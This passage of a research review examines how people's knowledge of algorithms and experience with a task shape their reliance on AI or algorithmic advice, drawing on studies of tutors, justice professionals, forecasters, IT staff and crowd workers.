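Skill at the task had a different effect. People who got every practice case right switched their answers after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right, though the skilled group probably had fewer mistakes to correct. The skilled group followed an AI described as extensively tested about 20% of the time and one described as still in training about 16% of the time. The unskilled group followed both about equally. The AI described as tested was no more accurate in this experiment, but giving a tested AI more weight would be sensible in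 normal use.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that people at the top of the curve judge well. RealKM's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) describes research in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* which found that people with higher AI literacy overestimated their own competence more. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports what appears to be the same research, in which everyone who used ChatGPT overestimated their performance and the AI-literate users did so most. People who think they have done well have less reason to check, although overestimating one's results is different from following wrong advice.

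*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that the Dunning-Kruger comparison fits AI use poorly. An AI system can improve someone's work without improving their understanding of it, so good results no longer show that the person could spot a mistake. The evidence comes from only a few kinds of task, including law-school admission questions and mathematics tutoring.

Even people who know a system well can fail to use what they know. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and American air defences, and conclude that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's tracking and identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an organisational habit of leaving the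 system on its automatic settings, and operators can make little use of their knowledge when their organisation expects them to let the machine decide.

### Resisting bad advice or resisting all advice

*AI Knows Best?*, the 2025 tutoring study, shows that people can resist wrong advice without being better at recognising it. Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 workers recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort instead of their talent. Everyone first read guidelines and examples, then judged 20 responses under each of several conditions. They worked alone in one condition and saw GPT-4's answers in another, where 16 of the answers were right and 4 were wrong.

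With these labels, tutors over-relied less than the Prolific workers (66.0% against 75.5%). But they also under-relied more, giving the wrong answer after 20.6% of right labels, compared with 13.4% for the Prolific workers. The next table shows how often each group's answers matched the AI's, including when they could not see its label.

| Group | AI's answer | Matched it without seeing the label | Matched it with the label | Change in points |
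|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | Right | 74.9% | 79.4% | +4.5 |
| Tutors | Wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | +14.4 |
| Prolific workers | Right | 77.7% | 86.6% | +8.9 |
| Prolific workers | Wrong | 53.6% | 75.5% | +21.9 |

The labels influenced tutors less than Prolific workers, whether the labels were right or wrong. But tutors were hardly better at telling when the AI was wrong. The gap between following right and wrong labels was 13.4 points for tutors and 11.1 for Prolific workers.

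The tutors were also less accurate overall. Averaged over all conditions, they were right 71.2% of the time and the Prolific workers 74.7%. With labels alone, the figures were 70.3% and 74.2%, though that gap could be due to chance. In a set of 20 cases, the tutors made about 0.4 fewer mistakes than the Prolific workers when the label was wrong, but about 1.2 more when it was right. If each group had kept following right and wrong labels at its own rates, the tutors would have been more accurate only with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time.

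The result provides little evidence about people who are better at a task, because the tutors were no better at this one than the Prolific workers. Without AI, tutors were right 69.6% of the time and Prolific workers 71.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tutors may have resisted the AI's wrong recommendations because they felt that praise was their subject. They also resisted less when the AI explained its answer in writing. Tutors then gave the wrong answer after 75.0% of wrong recommendations and Prolific workers after 79.7%, and the difference between the groups was no longer clear.

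*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found a similar contrast between dermatologists and non-experts who judged art. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologists kept their answer about 85% of the time and the non-experts about 67%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologists corrected it 10% of the time and the non-experts 31%. Misleading advice lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by 7 points and the non-experts' by 17. The dermatology figures are very close to those of Küper and colleagues, so the two studies may share data.

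In the art task, the people who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right. We would expect this if they differed mainly in how readily they took advice, rather than in how well they recognised mistakes. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes the same trade-off in its literature summary, with novices more easily misled and experts more likely to ignore correct advice.

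### Knowing the algorithm and knowing the case

*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) compared people with different kinds of knowledge. The researchers recruited 541 crowd workers and 68 specialists between December 2020 and July 2021. Some specialists were students or professionals in data science, who know how algorithms work. The others came from fields such as criminology, psychology and social work, and many worked for the justice department of Catalonia, Spain.

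Each participant saw 23 facts about a released prisoner, such as history of violence and drug use, and estimated the chance that the person would return to prison within two years. Most then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The algorithm was a new version of RisCanvi, the tool that Catalonia's prison system uses. After three practice cases, in which they learned the true outcome, participants judged 11 cases adapted from real records. Three of the 11 people had reoffended.

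The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender receives a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Three reoffenders and eight others make 24 pairs, so the algorithm's AUC of 0.75 means it ranked 18 of them correctly. The table gives the results for people who estimated risk as a percentage, but the group sizes also include people who used another scale.

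| Group | People in the whole group | AUC before advice | AUC after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, second round | 146 | 0.582 | 0.665 |
| Crowd workers, third round | 148 | 0.590 | 0.669 |
| Data-science students | 14 | 0.652 | 0.690 |
| Data-science professionals | 11 | 0.736 | 0.729 |
| Criminology students | 4 | 0.771 | 0.833 |
| Justice professionals, first group | 25 | 0.636 | 0.773 |
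| Justice professionals, second group | 14 | 0.549 | 0.701 |

The justice professionals started at about the same level as the crowd workers but finished higher, so their advantage came mostly from how they used the advice. The professionals went from about 15 correctly ranked pairs to between 18 and 19, slightly above the algorithm's score.

The professionals used the algorithm's advice, although experts often ignore algorithms. People with expertise in the field revised 37% of their estimates, compared with 26% for crowd workers and 13% for data scientists. The data scientists knew the most about algorithms but relied on this one least, which is the opposite of what the misplaced-trust explanation predicts. Their initial estimates were fairly accurate, so they had less to gain from the advice, and the professionals among them gained nothing.

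In later group discussions, data scientists said that when the algorithm disagreed with them, they moved their estimate halfway towards its estimate. The justice specialists sometimes did this too, but said they kept their own estimate when they felt sure of it. If their confidence was justified, this is how they should have used their knowledge of the case. But some of them thought they were using the same RisCanvi they used at work, although the instructions said otherwise. Their heavier reliance on the algorithm may have come from familiarity with the tool, and it helped because the algorithm's estimates were better than their own first estimates.

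There is little direct evidence that participants could tell when the algorithm was wrong. Portela and colleagues found that how far people changed their estimates depended more on how many cases they had already seen than on whether the algorithm had judged the risk correctly. Numeracy, measured with three questions on probability and percentages, was not linked to accuracy.

The professionals' advantage also depended on how the screen presented risk. Among participants who used a score from 0 to 10 that compared each prisoner with others, the two groups of professionals finished at 0.673 and 0.594, and the crowd workers at 0.622 and 0.655. The samples were small, and only six people from the second group of professionals used the percentage scale, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

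### Statistical knowledge and stated trust

Knowledge may affect people's willingness to trust an algorithm before they see any of its advice. Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, studied this with 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants answered 14 questions from a test of statistical literacy, the ability to understand and evaluate statistical results. They also rated their familiarity with AI, data and algorithms from 0 to 5.

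They then read 12 short scenarios. Half involved low stakes, such as an app that recommends restaurants or sorts emails, and half involved high stakes, such as software that selects job candidates, controls a car's brakes or decides which patients to treat first. Participants rated how likely they were to trust each scenario's algorithm regularly and to recommend it, again from 0 to 5.

People with higher statistical literacy tended to trust algorithms less when the stakes were high and more when they were low. According to the researchers' model, in high-stakes scenarios, someone who answered every test question correctly would rate their trust about 0.6 points lower than someone who answered none correctly. In low-stakes scenarios, the rating would be about 0.6 points higher if the scenario briefly described the algorithm's method and accuracy, and about 0.25 points higher if it did not.

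Self-rated familiarity had a much larger association with trust. Each extra point of familiarity went with a trust rating about 0.55 points higher, nearly enough to cancel the difference in trust between people with the worst and best test scores in a high-stakes scenario. Some people may move any slider further to the right than others do, which would exaggerate the link between two ratings on the same scale. Still, when the stakes were high, trust rose with self-rated familiarity and fell with statistical knowledge.

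Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues suggest that people who understand statistics realise that an algorithm can be accurate on average and still fail in an individual case, or repeat biases in its data. This is plausible, but participants only rated imaginary situations, so the study didn't measure whether they made good decisions. High stakes make mistakes more serious without making an algorithm less accurate, and some of the high-stakes scenarios described an algorithm that predicted well. Someone who distrusted such an algorithm might have been sensibly cautious or might have rejected good advice.

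The study also used a convenience sample, recruited through social media, with an average age of 26. The researchers left out the 1,339 people who gave incomplete answers. The survey was long and included a statistics test, so those who finished it may have been more comfortable with numbers than those who gave up.

### Other differences between professionals and crowd workers

Professionals differ from crowd workers in more than knowledge. They may try harder because they care about the subject, or resist advice because agreeing with a machine would make their training seem unnecessary. Crowd workers may hurry because they earn more per hour that way. Any of these could produce differences that look like effects of knowledge.

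Portela and colleagues took some precautions against careless work. They paid crowd workers £7.50 an hour, plus a £1 bonus for an AUC above 0.7, and excluded people who left cases unfinished or took less than five minutes or more than an hour. In the second round they excluded 137 people and kept 146, so the remaining crowd workers were probably more careful than usual. Many of the specialists in the group discussions, however, admitted that they had gone through the first few cases quickly and without much thought.

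Expecting help from the algorithm may also have led people to put less thought into their first answers, as Portela and colleagues suggest. In both the second and third rounds, a control group of 17 crowd workers judged the cases without seeing the algorithm's estimates. Their AUC was about 0.65, higher than that of the other crowd workers' first estimates and almost as high as that of the estimates those workers revised after seeing the algorithm's. If expecting help did reduce effort, part of the advice's apparent benefit was only the recovery of accuracy lost in the first answers. The same could be true of the professionals, who had no control group.

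In the tutoring study, effort seems a less likely explanation. With AI labels, tutors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on each case and Prolific workers spent 6.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But time is only a rough measure of effort, and the groups differed in other ways, including average age (22 for tutors and 39 for Prolific workers).

Suresh and colleagues recruited all their volunteers through the same channels, so the top group's resistance to wrong recommendations is harder to attribute to profession or pay. But people who do well on a knowledge test may still be more careful than others, and that care could protect them from bad advice regardless of what they know about algorithms.

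## The view that experienced users trust the aid too little

The tutors who resisted GPT-4's wrong labels in 2025 also resisted more of its correct ones. A third view is that experienced people, who know the task, typically prefer their own judgment and discard advice that would have improved their decisions. Familiarity would then lower accuracy, as the misplaced-trust explanation also predicts, but because people rely on the aid too little.

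Suppose a lender with 20 years' experience correctly predicts whether borrowers will repay in 75 cases out of 100, and his bank's software does so in 85 of the same 100 cases. They disagree about 20 cases. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time they disagree: the software in 15 cases and the lender in 5. If he always keeps his own answer, he makes 10 more mistakes than if he always follows the software. He could do better than the software by overruling it in only those 5 cases, and his experience may convince him that he can pick them out. But if he can't tell them from the other 15, he would do better to follow the software every time.

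### National security professionals

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Logg and colleagues (2019). They recruited 70 national security professionals, mostly US government employees or contractors, and 301 lay people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The professionals made forecasts at work more often than the lay people did, but they averaged only 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day).

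Everyone guessed the weight of the person in the photograph from the researchers' earlier experiment. They also estimated the probability of three events:

- Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016
- a North American country, the EU or one of its members imposing sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016
- the United Kingdom formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017

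They then received advice and could revise their answers. For the three events, the advice came from an online forecasting tournament. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced it and others that it was the forecasters' average, but both groups saw the same numbers.

Lay people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals discounted it heavily however it was labeled, giving it less than the 30% weight that people typically give to advice. So they seem to have been reluctant to take advice from anyone, rather than particularly averse to algorithms.

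The researchers scored the three forecasts with the Brier score, a measure of error that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. When the advice was labeled as human, the two groups were about equally accurate. When it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the lay people were more accurate than the professionals. Since the advice itself was identical, the most likely reason is the extra weight lay people gave to the algorithm.

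However, three events are too few to measure the loss well, and the advice was not uniformly good. The advised probability that Tesla would pass 80,000 cars was 20%, and the company fell just short (a Brier score of 0.08). The probability for Britain's departure notice was 54%, and the notice came in March 2017 (0.42). The probability for the cyber sanctions was 12%, and they came on 29 December 2016, two days before the deadline (1.55). The advice averaged 0.68, and someone who answered 50% to every question would have done better, with 0.50. Discounting the advice should have helped on the cyber question, so the professionals presumably lost more on the other two.

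The professionals also differed from the lay people in age and sex. They were seven years older on average, and all but three were men. They may have been less open to advice for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that people resist advice partly because they are attached to their own answers. The 403 participants chose whether a statistical model's estimate or a human's would determine their bonus. The share who chose the model was 88% when the alternative was another participant's estimate and 66% when it was their own. Professionals probably have a higher opinion of their own estimates than these ordinary participants did.

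### Departing from a simple rule

The idea that knowledge leads people to neglect a good aid is much older than machine learning. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, gave people an aid simple enough to apply in their heads. Participants saw three grades from a student's report card and judged whether the student had won honours. The researchers told them that answering "honours" if the student had at least two A grades, and "no honours" otherwise, would be right 70% of the time.

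Most participants sometimes departed from the rule and scored lower than if they had always followed it. Someone who overrides such a rule at random spoils seven right answers for every three wrong ones corrected. One group read a warning that most people could not beat 70% and that those who tried did much worse, but even this did not make them stick to the rule. Feedback after each case made people depart from the rule more often, perhaps because they took each of its mistakes as a sign that they should try something else, although no method could have been right every time.

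In a second experiment, reported in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), participants took a quiz on baseball and then picked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 seasons. They saw each player's batting record and his team's final position, and learned that choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. People who did badly on the quiz used this rule more and picked more winners than people who did well, but those who did well were more confident in their picks.

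This result fits the third view almost exactly. The participants who knew more did worse because they used the aid less. But the quiz tested the rules of baseball, and someone can know the rules thoroughly without knowing how voters choose the best player. The participants who scored well on the quiz had knowledge that felt relevant but helped them little with the task.

The correlation between confidence and neglect does not prove that one causes the other. People might ignore an aid because using it seems unprofessional or impersonal, and then justify the choice by saying they do well enough without it. Sieck and Arkes reasoned that if overconfidence is the cause, reducing it should make people use the aid more. They gave students five facts about a prospective juror and asked them to judge whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. The students could consult a statistical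 equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, and they did worse than the equation.

Telling students whether each answer was right did not make them less overconfident, and neither did the first method of showing them how their confidence compared with their accuracy. In the third experiment, students who received a stronger version of that method became less overconfident, relied more on the equation and made better judgments. This supports overconfidence as a cause of neglect, at least among students with no professional reputation to protect.

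Professionals neglect simple aids too. Sieck and Arkes cite Corey and Merenstein (1987), who developed a formula for recognising acute heart disease in emergency patients. Once doctors could choose whether to use it, they used it for only 2.8% of patients. Sieck and Arkes also cite a 2001 survey in which 96% of American emergency physicians knew of a rule for diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time. Effort may explain some of this, because a busy doctor has to collect the facts a formula requires.

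### Ten practice forecasts

In the experiments on professionals and baseball fans, participants already had their experience, so the experienced ones may have differed from the others in other ways too. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, avoided this problem by giving experience to only some participants. In December 2020, 288 students at Osaka University saw graphs of a year's share prices for unnamed American companies and forecast what each price would be 30 days later. Then they saw an algorithm's forecast and made a final forecast.

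Some students had a good algorithm and others a poor one. The researchers told each student their algorithm's average error, which was 4.9% of the true price for the good one and 18.4% for the poor one. Some students began the main task immediately. Others first practised on ten graphs and learned either their own errors or both their own and the algorithm's. During practice, the students' forecasts were off by about 8%, which was worse than the good algorithm but better than the poor one.

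The table shows how much the students relied on the algorithm. In one task, they had to submit either their own forecast or the algorithm's, so the figure is the share of forecasts for which they chose the algorithm's. In the other, they could submit any number, and the figure is the average weight of advice.

| Algorithm | Practice | Choosing one forecast | Submitting any number |
|---|---|---|---|
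| Good | None | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Good | Saw own errors | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Good | Saw own and algorithm's errors | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Poor | None | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Poor | Saw own errors | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Poor | Saw own and algorithm's errors | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Students who had practised and seen their own errors relied less on both algorithms. For the good algorithm, the drop was clear only when they had to choose between the two forecasts. It is still striking, because these students had just learned that the algorithm was better than they were. Tse and colleagues suggest that students without practice expected their own errors to be larger than 8%, and that practice improved students' opinion of themselves.

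Relying less on an algorithm can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which forecast is better. Suppose a student's own error averages 8% and the student takes the algorithm's forecast in a fixed share of cases, without knowing which forecast is closer. The average error is then:

average error = (share of own forecasts × own error) + (share of algorithm's forecasts × algorithm's error)

Cutting the good algorithm's share from 62% to 48% raises the average error from 6.1% to 6.5%, while cutting the poor algorithm's share from 48% to 20% lowers it from 13.0% to 10.1%. The decrease is much larger than the increase, partly because the poor algorithm is 10.4 percentage points worse than the student while the good one is only 3.1 points better, and partly because the students cut their reliance on the poor algorithm more.

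The actual results were similar, though the poor algorithm hurt accuracy less than its stated record implied. When students had to choose between the forecasts, those who had practised and seen their own errors finished with an error of 6.1% using the good algorithm, which was not measurably worse than that of students who had skipped practice and relied on the algorithm more. With the poor algorithm, the final error was 10.3% without practice and 7.8% with it, some of which improvement came from the better first forecasts that practised students made.

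These results only partly support the third view. Experience made people rely less on an algorithm that forecast better than they did, but any harm to their forecasts was too small to detect. The clearer mistake was relying too much on the poor algorithm. Even the students who had learned that they could beat it took some of its advice, and their final forecasts were worse than their first ones.

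Practice also helped students tell good algorithms from poor ones. Among those who could submit any number, reliance on the good and poor algorithms was almost the same without practice (0.52 and 0.47), but students who had seen their own errors relied much more on the good one (0.44 and 0.17). A student who hears that an algorithm is off by 18.4% cannot judge whether that is bad without knowing how well people usually do.

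*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found that revealing an adviser's quality had a similar effect when people had to detect lies in game-show transcripts. Low-quality AI advice made them less accurate than they were alone, but their accuracy recovered once they learned the adviser's quality. High-quality advice helped whether or not they knew its quality.

### Senior staff at an IT help desk

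Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied people with up to 15 years of experience in their jobs. A large Indian technology company tested a new tool on 154 of its IT support staff, who resolve problems that employees report. The tool read the description of a problem and listed likely solutions, and its first suggestion was right about 90% of the time. In a four-hour session, each person worked on four problems with the tool and four without it, which were usually slightly changed versions of the same problems.

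Only staff with moderate experience resolved clearly more problems with the tool than without it. The most experienced did about as well either way, and the least experienced did worse with the tool. Using Simonsohn's two-lines test, the researchers confirmed that the tool's benefit rose and then fell with experience.

Both the newest staff and senior staff tended to give up on problems for which the tool had offered the right solution, but apparently for different reasons. The problems the newest staff gave up on took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to solve than the ones the newest staff attempted, and the newest staff told the researchers they did not know enough to judge the suggestions. The problems senior staff gave up on were no harder than the ones they attempted. When senior staff did attempt a problem with the tool, they were the most likely to solve it, so they could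 use the tool well but often chose not to.

In interviews, senior staff said that the tool's short labels did not give them enough information to run a solution "blindly". They also felt responsible for the possible consequences, such as an important server going down. The company counted only how many problems people resolved, so someone who set one aside to protect a server got no credit for it. In normal work, some apparent under-reliance may be reasonable caution about rare but serious mistakes.

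### People who consider themselves experts

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested whether an AI adviser could overcome this resistance by abstaining, or declining to advise, on some decisions. Wolczynski and colleagues recruited people online to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan, and analysed the answers of 455. One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and received no advice on two of the decisions.

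The researchers called people experts if their ratings of their own financial skill were in the top 30%, so the 115 experts did not need any qualifications. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

| Self-rated skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

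The 35-point gap between self-described experts and other users shrank to about 15 points when the AI sometimes abstained. Most of the change came from the experts, since the small decline among other users could have been due to chance.

Some rejections did no harm, because each decision had two good answers and the AI sometimes recommended one to a person who had already chosen the other. Rejecting the advice did harm only when the person's first answer was wrong. When the AI advised every time, self-described experts accepted 57% of these corrections early in the session but only 41% later. In the abstention group, they accepted 61% early and 67% later. Continuous advice therefore seems to have made the experts less willing to accept corrections, though these figures come from only 182 decisions.

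The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's opinion with one's own. Self-described experts found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained, rating it 2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale, while the other participants found it equally demanding either way. But the researchers estimate from their model that this relief raised the experts' acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, so it explains little of the 15-point difference in the table.

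People's response to the AI's abstentions depended on how skilled they thought they were, rather than on their actual skill. When the researchers grouped people by how often their first answers were right, abstention no longer affected the groups differently.

The AI's advice was always sound, so participants could not benefit from being sceptical. Some who rejected its good advice might also have rejected bad advice, but the results could not show this. The experiment shows that people who feel expert can fail to use good advice, but not that they would do worse overall with an aid that made mistakes.

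### How the two kinds of familiarity can cancel out

The misplaced-trust explanation and the third view may both be partly right, because they mostly concern different kinds of familiarity. Knowing about algorithms often makes people more willing to rely on an aid, while knowing the task often makes them less willing. Gill and colleagues (2024) summarise earlier research similarly, and add that in some studies reliance rose with task experience up to a point and then fell. In the stock-index experiment by Mahmud and colleagues (2024), the effects of both kinds of familiarity appeared in the same people.

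A study that combines the two kinds of familiarity can miss both effects. The table gives invented figures for how much weight four groups of people put on an algorithm's advice when pricing used cars.

| | New to pricing cars | Experienced at pricing cars |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows little about algorithms** | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| **Knows a lot about algorithms** | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Suppose a researcher adds the two kinds of familiarity into one score. People with the lowest score give the advice a weight of 0.45, and so do people with the highest. Experienced dealers who know little about algorithms give it 0.30, and programmers who have never priced a car give it 0.60. Both of these groups score in the middle, and if they are the same size, their average weight is also 0.45. The researcher would conclude that familiarity makes no difference, although experience with pricing cars lowers the weight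 by 0.15 and familiarity with algorithms raises it by the same amount.

Opposing effects can also cancel out when familiarity is a matter of degree. Suppose each extra standard deviation of algorithm familiarity raises reliance by *a*, and each extra standard deviation of task familiarity lowers it by *b*. If a researcher averages the two standardised ratings, each extra point on that average changes reliance by *a* − *b*, which is zero when the effects are equally strong.

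A study that measures only one kind of familiarity will still misestimate its effect if people who have one kind tend to have the other. When the correlation between them is *r*, a study that measures only algorithm familiarity finds an effect of *a* − *rb*. With the correlation of 0.48 that Mahmud and colleagues found, and with *a* and *b* both 0.2, the estimate is 0.2 − (0.48 × 0.2), or about half the real effect. To separate the two effects, researchers have to measure both kinds of familiarity in the same people and estimate their effects together.

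### Findings that do not fit

Experience in the field tends to make people rely on the aid less, and knowledge of algorithms tends to make them rely on it more, but there are several exceptions. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, people with more experience of strategy games relied on the algorithm more, as did people who knew algorithms better. In the 2024 study of reoffending by Portela and colleagues, both tendencies were reversed: specialists in the field revised their estimates more often than crowd workers did, and data scientists less often.

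The experiment with national security professionals contains another exception. Logg and colleagues measured familiarity with algorithms by asking, "How certain are you that you know what an algorithm is?" People who said they were more certain gave less weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. Their answers were also related to forecasting accuracy, but Logg and colleagues do not report whether the more certain people did better or worse. The question may partly measure general self-confidence, which would explain why people who said they were more certain relied less on both kinds of advice.

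Experience with AI can reduce reliance even when reliance is measured less ambiguously. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had used AI before were less likely to switch to the AI's answer than people who had not.

These exceptions make more sense if people's reliance on an aid depends on how much they trust it compared with their own judgment. People who know algorithms usually trust them more, but those who have often seen them fail may trust them less. Experience with a task usually makes people more confident in their own judgment, though it can also teach them how hard the task is. A criminologist may know better than a member of the public how hard it is to predict who will return to prison, and so may be more willing to take help.

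Gill and colleagues offer a related explanation for their result, based on Allen and Choudhury's argument that experience makes people more resistant to algorithms but also better at judging them. Rock-paper-scissors players saw after every round whether the advice would have won, so the better judgment of experienced players may have outweighed their resistance. The national security professionals couldn't learn this way, because they made their final forecasts before anyone knew what would happen.

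## The view that self-rated familiarity does not measure knowledge

In the 2026 experiment on financial advice, people's self-rated skill predicted how they responded when the AI abstained, but their actual skill did not. A fourth view, based on this kind of mismatch, is that people's ratings of their familiarity with algorithms may reflect self-confidence or careless clicking more than knowledge. If so, a link between high ratings and poor decisions would be little help in understanding how knowledge of algorithms affects judgment. The link itself may also be weak or absent.

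Two people may both tick "very familiar" when a survey asks about machine learning, even if one builds such systems for a living and the other uses a chatbot every day to write emails. Both may be answering honestly, but a researcher who sees only the ticks will put them in the same group.

### Self-ratings and test scores

In a 2020 study by Suresh and colleagues, participants rated their own knowledge of machine learning, from none to expert, before taking the knowledge test. The researchers counted fewer than four right answers to the 11 machine-learning questions as a low score and seven or more as a high one. Low scorers' self-ratings were spread almost evenly across all five levels, and more low scorers than medium or high scorers had called themselves experts.

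This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts people in groups of very different sizes (92 low scorers, 64 medium scorers and 19 high scorers). An even spread puts about 18 of the low scorers at each level, so about 18 of them called themselves experts. If 17 of the 19 high scorers had done the same, low scorers would still have been the larger group of "experts", even though only 20% of them had chosen that rating, compared with 89% of high scorers. The ratings may therefore have contained some information about knowledge. But a researcher who selected the self-described experts would still have got more low scorers than high scorers.

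The way Suresh and colleagues chose participants may have exaggerated the problem. To get a varied group, they selected people partly by self-rated expertise, so the sample may have contained more self-described experts than an ordinary one. They also had to write their own test, because no validated test of machine-learning knowledge existed. A specialist could miss questions about unfamiliar branches of the field, though a real expert seems unlikely to get only three of the 11 right.

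More recent work, including *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), also finds that self-ratings are a poor guide. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own skill with generative AI did not predict how carefully they managed a chatbot during a science task or how well they did the task. A workshop clearly changed how the students used the chatbot but hardly changed their ratings, so people can improve at using AI without feeling more skilled.

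The misplaced-trust explanation could still hold even if self-ratings are inaccurate, because it concerns people who feel familiar with algorithms, and a self-rating may measure that feeling quite well. Suresh and colleagues do not report whether self-described experts followed more wrong recommendations than other people did, a comparison that would have tested the explanation.

### Predicting who will return to court

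For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked workers on Mechanical Turk in June 2018 to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, either by missing court or by being arrested again. The defendants were real people whom American courts had released, so the researchers could check each prediction against what had happened. They measured the accuracy of the predictions and had the workers rate their own familiarity with algorithms and with the task.

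The 554 participants each judged 25 defendants, drawn at random from a pool of 500. They read a short profile of each defendant, giving age, race, gender, alleged offence and criminal record, and chose a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. An algorithm's prediction appeared with the profile for 304 participants but not for the other 250. Participants also rated their familiarity with machine learning and with the criminal justice system from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), averaging 2.4 for machine learning and 2.8 for criminal justice.

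Green and Chen scored each prediction with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

score = 1 − (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not, so a prediction of 30% scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 for a defendant who kept to the terms and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for one who broke them. The table shows the average scores and the scores that three mechanical ways of answering would get on the same 500 defendants, 29.8% of whom broke the terms.

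| Source of the predictions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clicking at random (calculated) | 0.650 |
| Always answering 50% (calculated) | 0.750 |
| Participants without the algorithm | 0.756 |
| Participants with the algorithm | 0.786 |
| Always answering 30% (calculated) | 0.791 |
| The algorithm | 0.807 |

The algorithm made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm itself, and slightly worse than someone who predicted a 30% risk for every defendant.

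Green and Chen then tested which personal characteristics predicted a participant's score. Only gender did, with women scoring slightly higher than men. They do not print the full analysis, but it presumably included both familiarity ratings, which their appendix lists among the participants' characteristics. If so, neither rating had a measurable link with accuracy. Even the gender result (p = 0.045) may be due to chance. Someone who tests six characteristics that make no difference has about a one in four chance of finding at least one statistically significant result.

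A small effect of familiarity could have escaped notice because each participant's score depended heavily on which 25 defendants they happened to receive. The algorithm's own average ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across these sets of defendants, a much wider range than the gap between unaided people and the algorithm. Green and Chen also analysed aided and unaided participants together. According to the misplaced-trust explanation, familiarity should do harm only when people have an aid to trust, so including the 250 people who worked alone would have diluted any such effect. Green and Chen designed the experiment to study racial bias rather than familiarity.

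### Higher ratings and lower scores

Green and Chen repeated much of this task in May 2020, again on Mechanical Turk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) reports on 2,140 participants, about half of whom judged criminal defendants and the rest loan applicants. This time participants rated their familiarity from 1 to 7. The table compares the participants who judged defendants with those of 2018. It shows each average rating as a percentage, where 0% is the bottom of its scale and 100% is the top.

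| | June 2018 | May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with machine learning | 35% | 62% |
| Familiarity with criminal justice | 45% | 68% |
| Score without the algorithm | 0.756 | 0.72 |
| Score with the algorithm | 0.786 | 0.75 |

Workers on the same website are unlikely to have learned so much about machine learning and the courts in two years. The new scale may have encouraged higher ratings, or a different kind of worker may have signed up. The share who said they had a college degree also rose, from 65.5% to 82.5%, which could mean that the sample was better educated or that more people gave false answers.

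The 2020 participants scored lower even though they felt more familiar with both subjects. They judged a different set of defendants, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But a researcher who merged the two samples would probably find that people who felt more familiar with the subjects were less accurate, even if familiarity made no difference within either sample. The same thing can happen in a single study that recruits people in several batches or from several places, unless the researchers compare people only within each batch or place.

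### Pricing used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the 2026 experiment on used cars, provides a clearer test because every participant had an aid and the researchers report how each kind of familiarity related to accuracy. The 240 participants, in Germany and Austria, had bought or evaluated a used car before but did not work in the trade. Each looked at photographs and details of 16 cars and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the right answers in advance. The aid, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, was right for 12 of the cars.

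Before the task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how familiar they were with assessing used-car prices. They also answered three questions about their knowledge of AI and six about their general willingness to trust it. The table shows how a rating one standard deviation above average related to the odds of a right answer. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the range covers the values that fit the data reasonably well.

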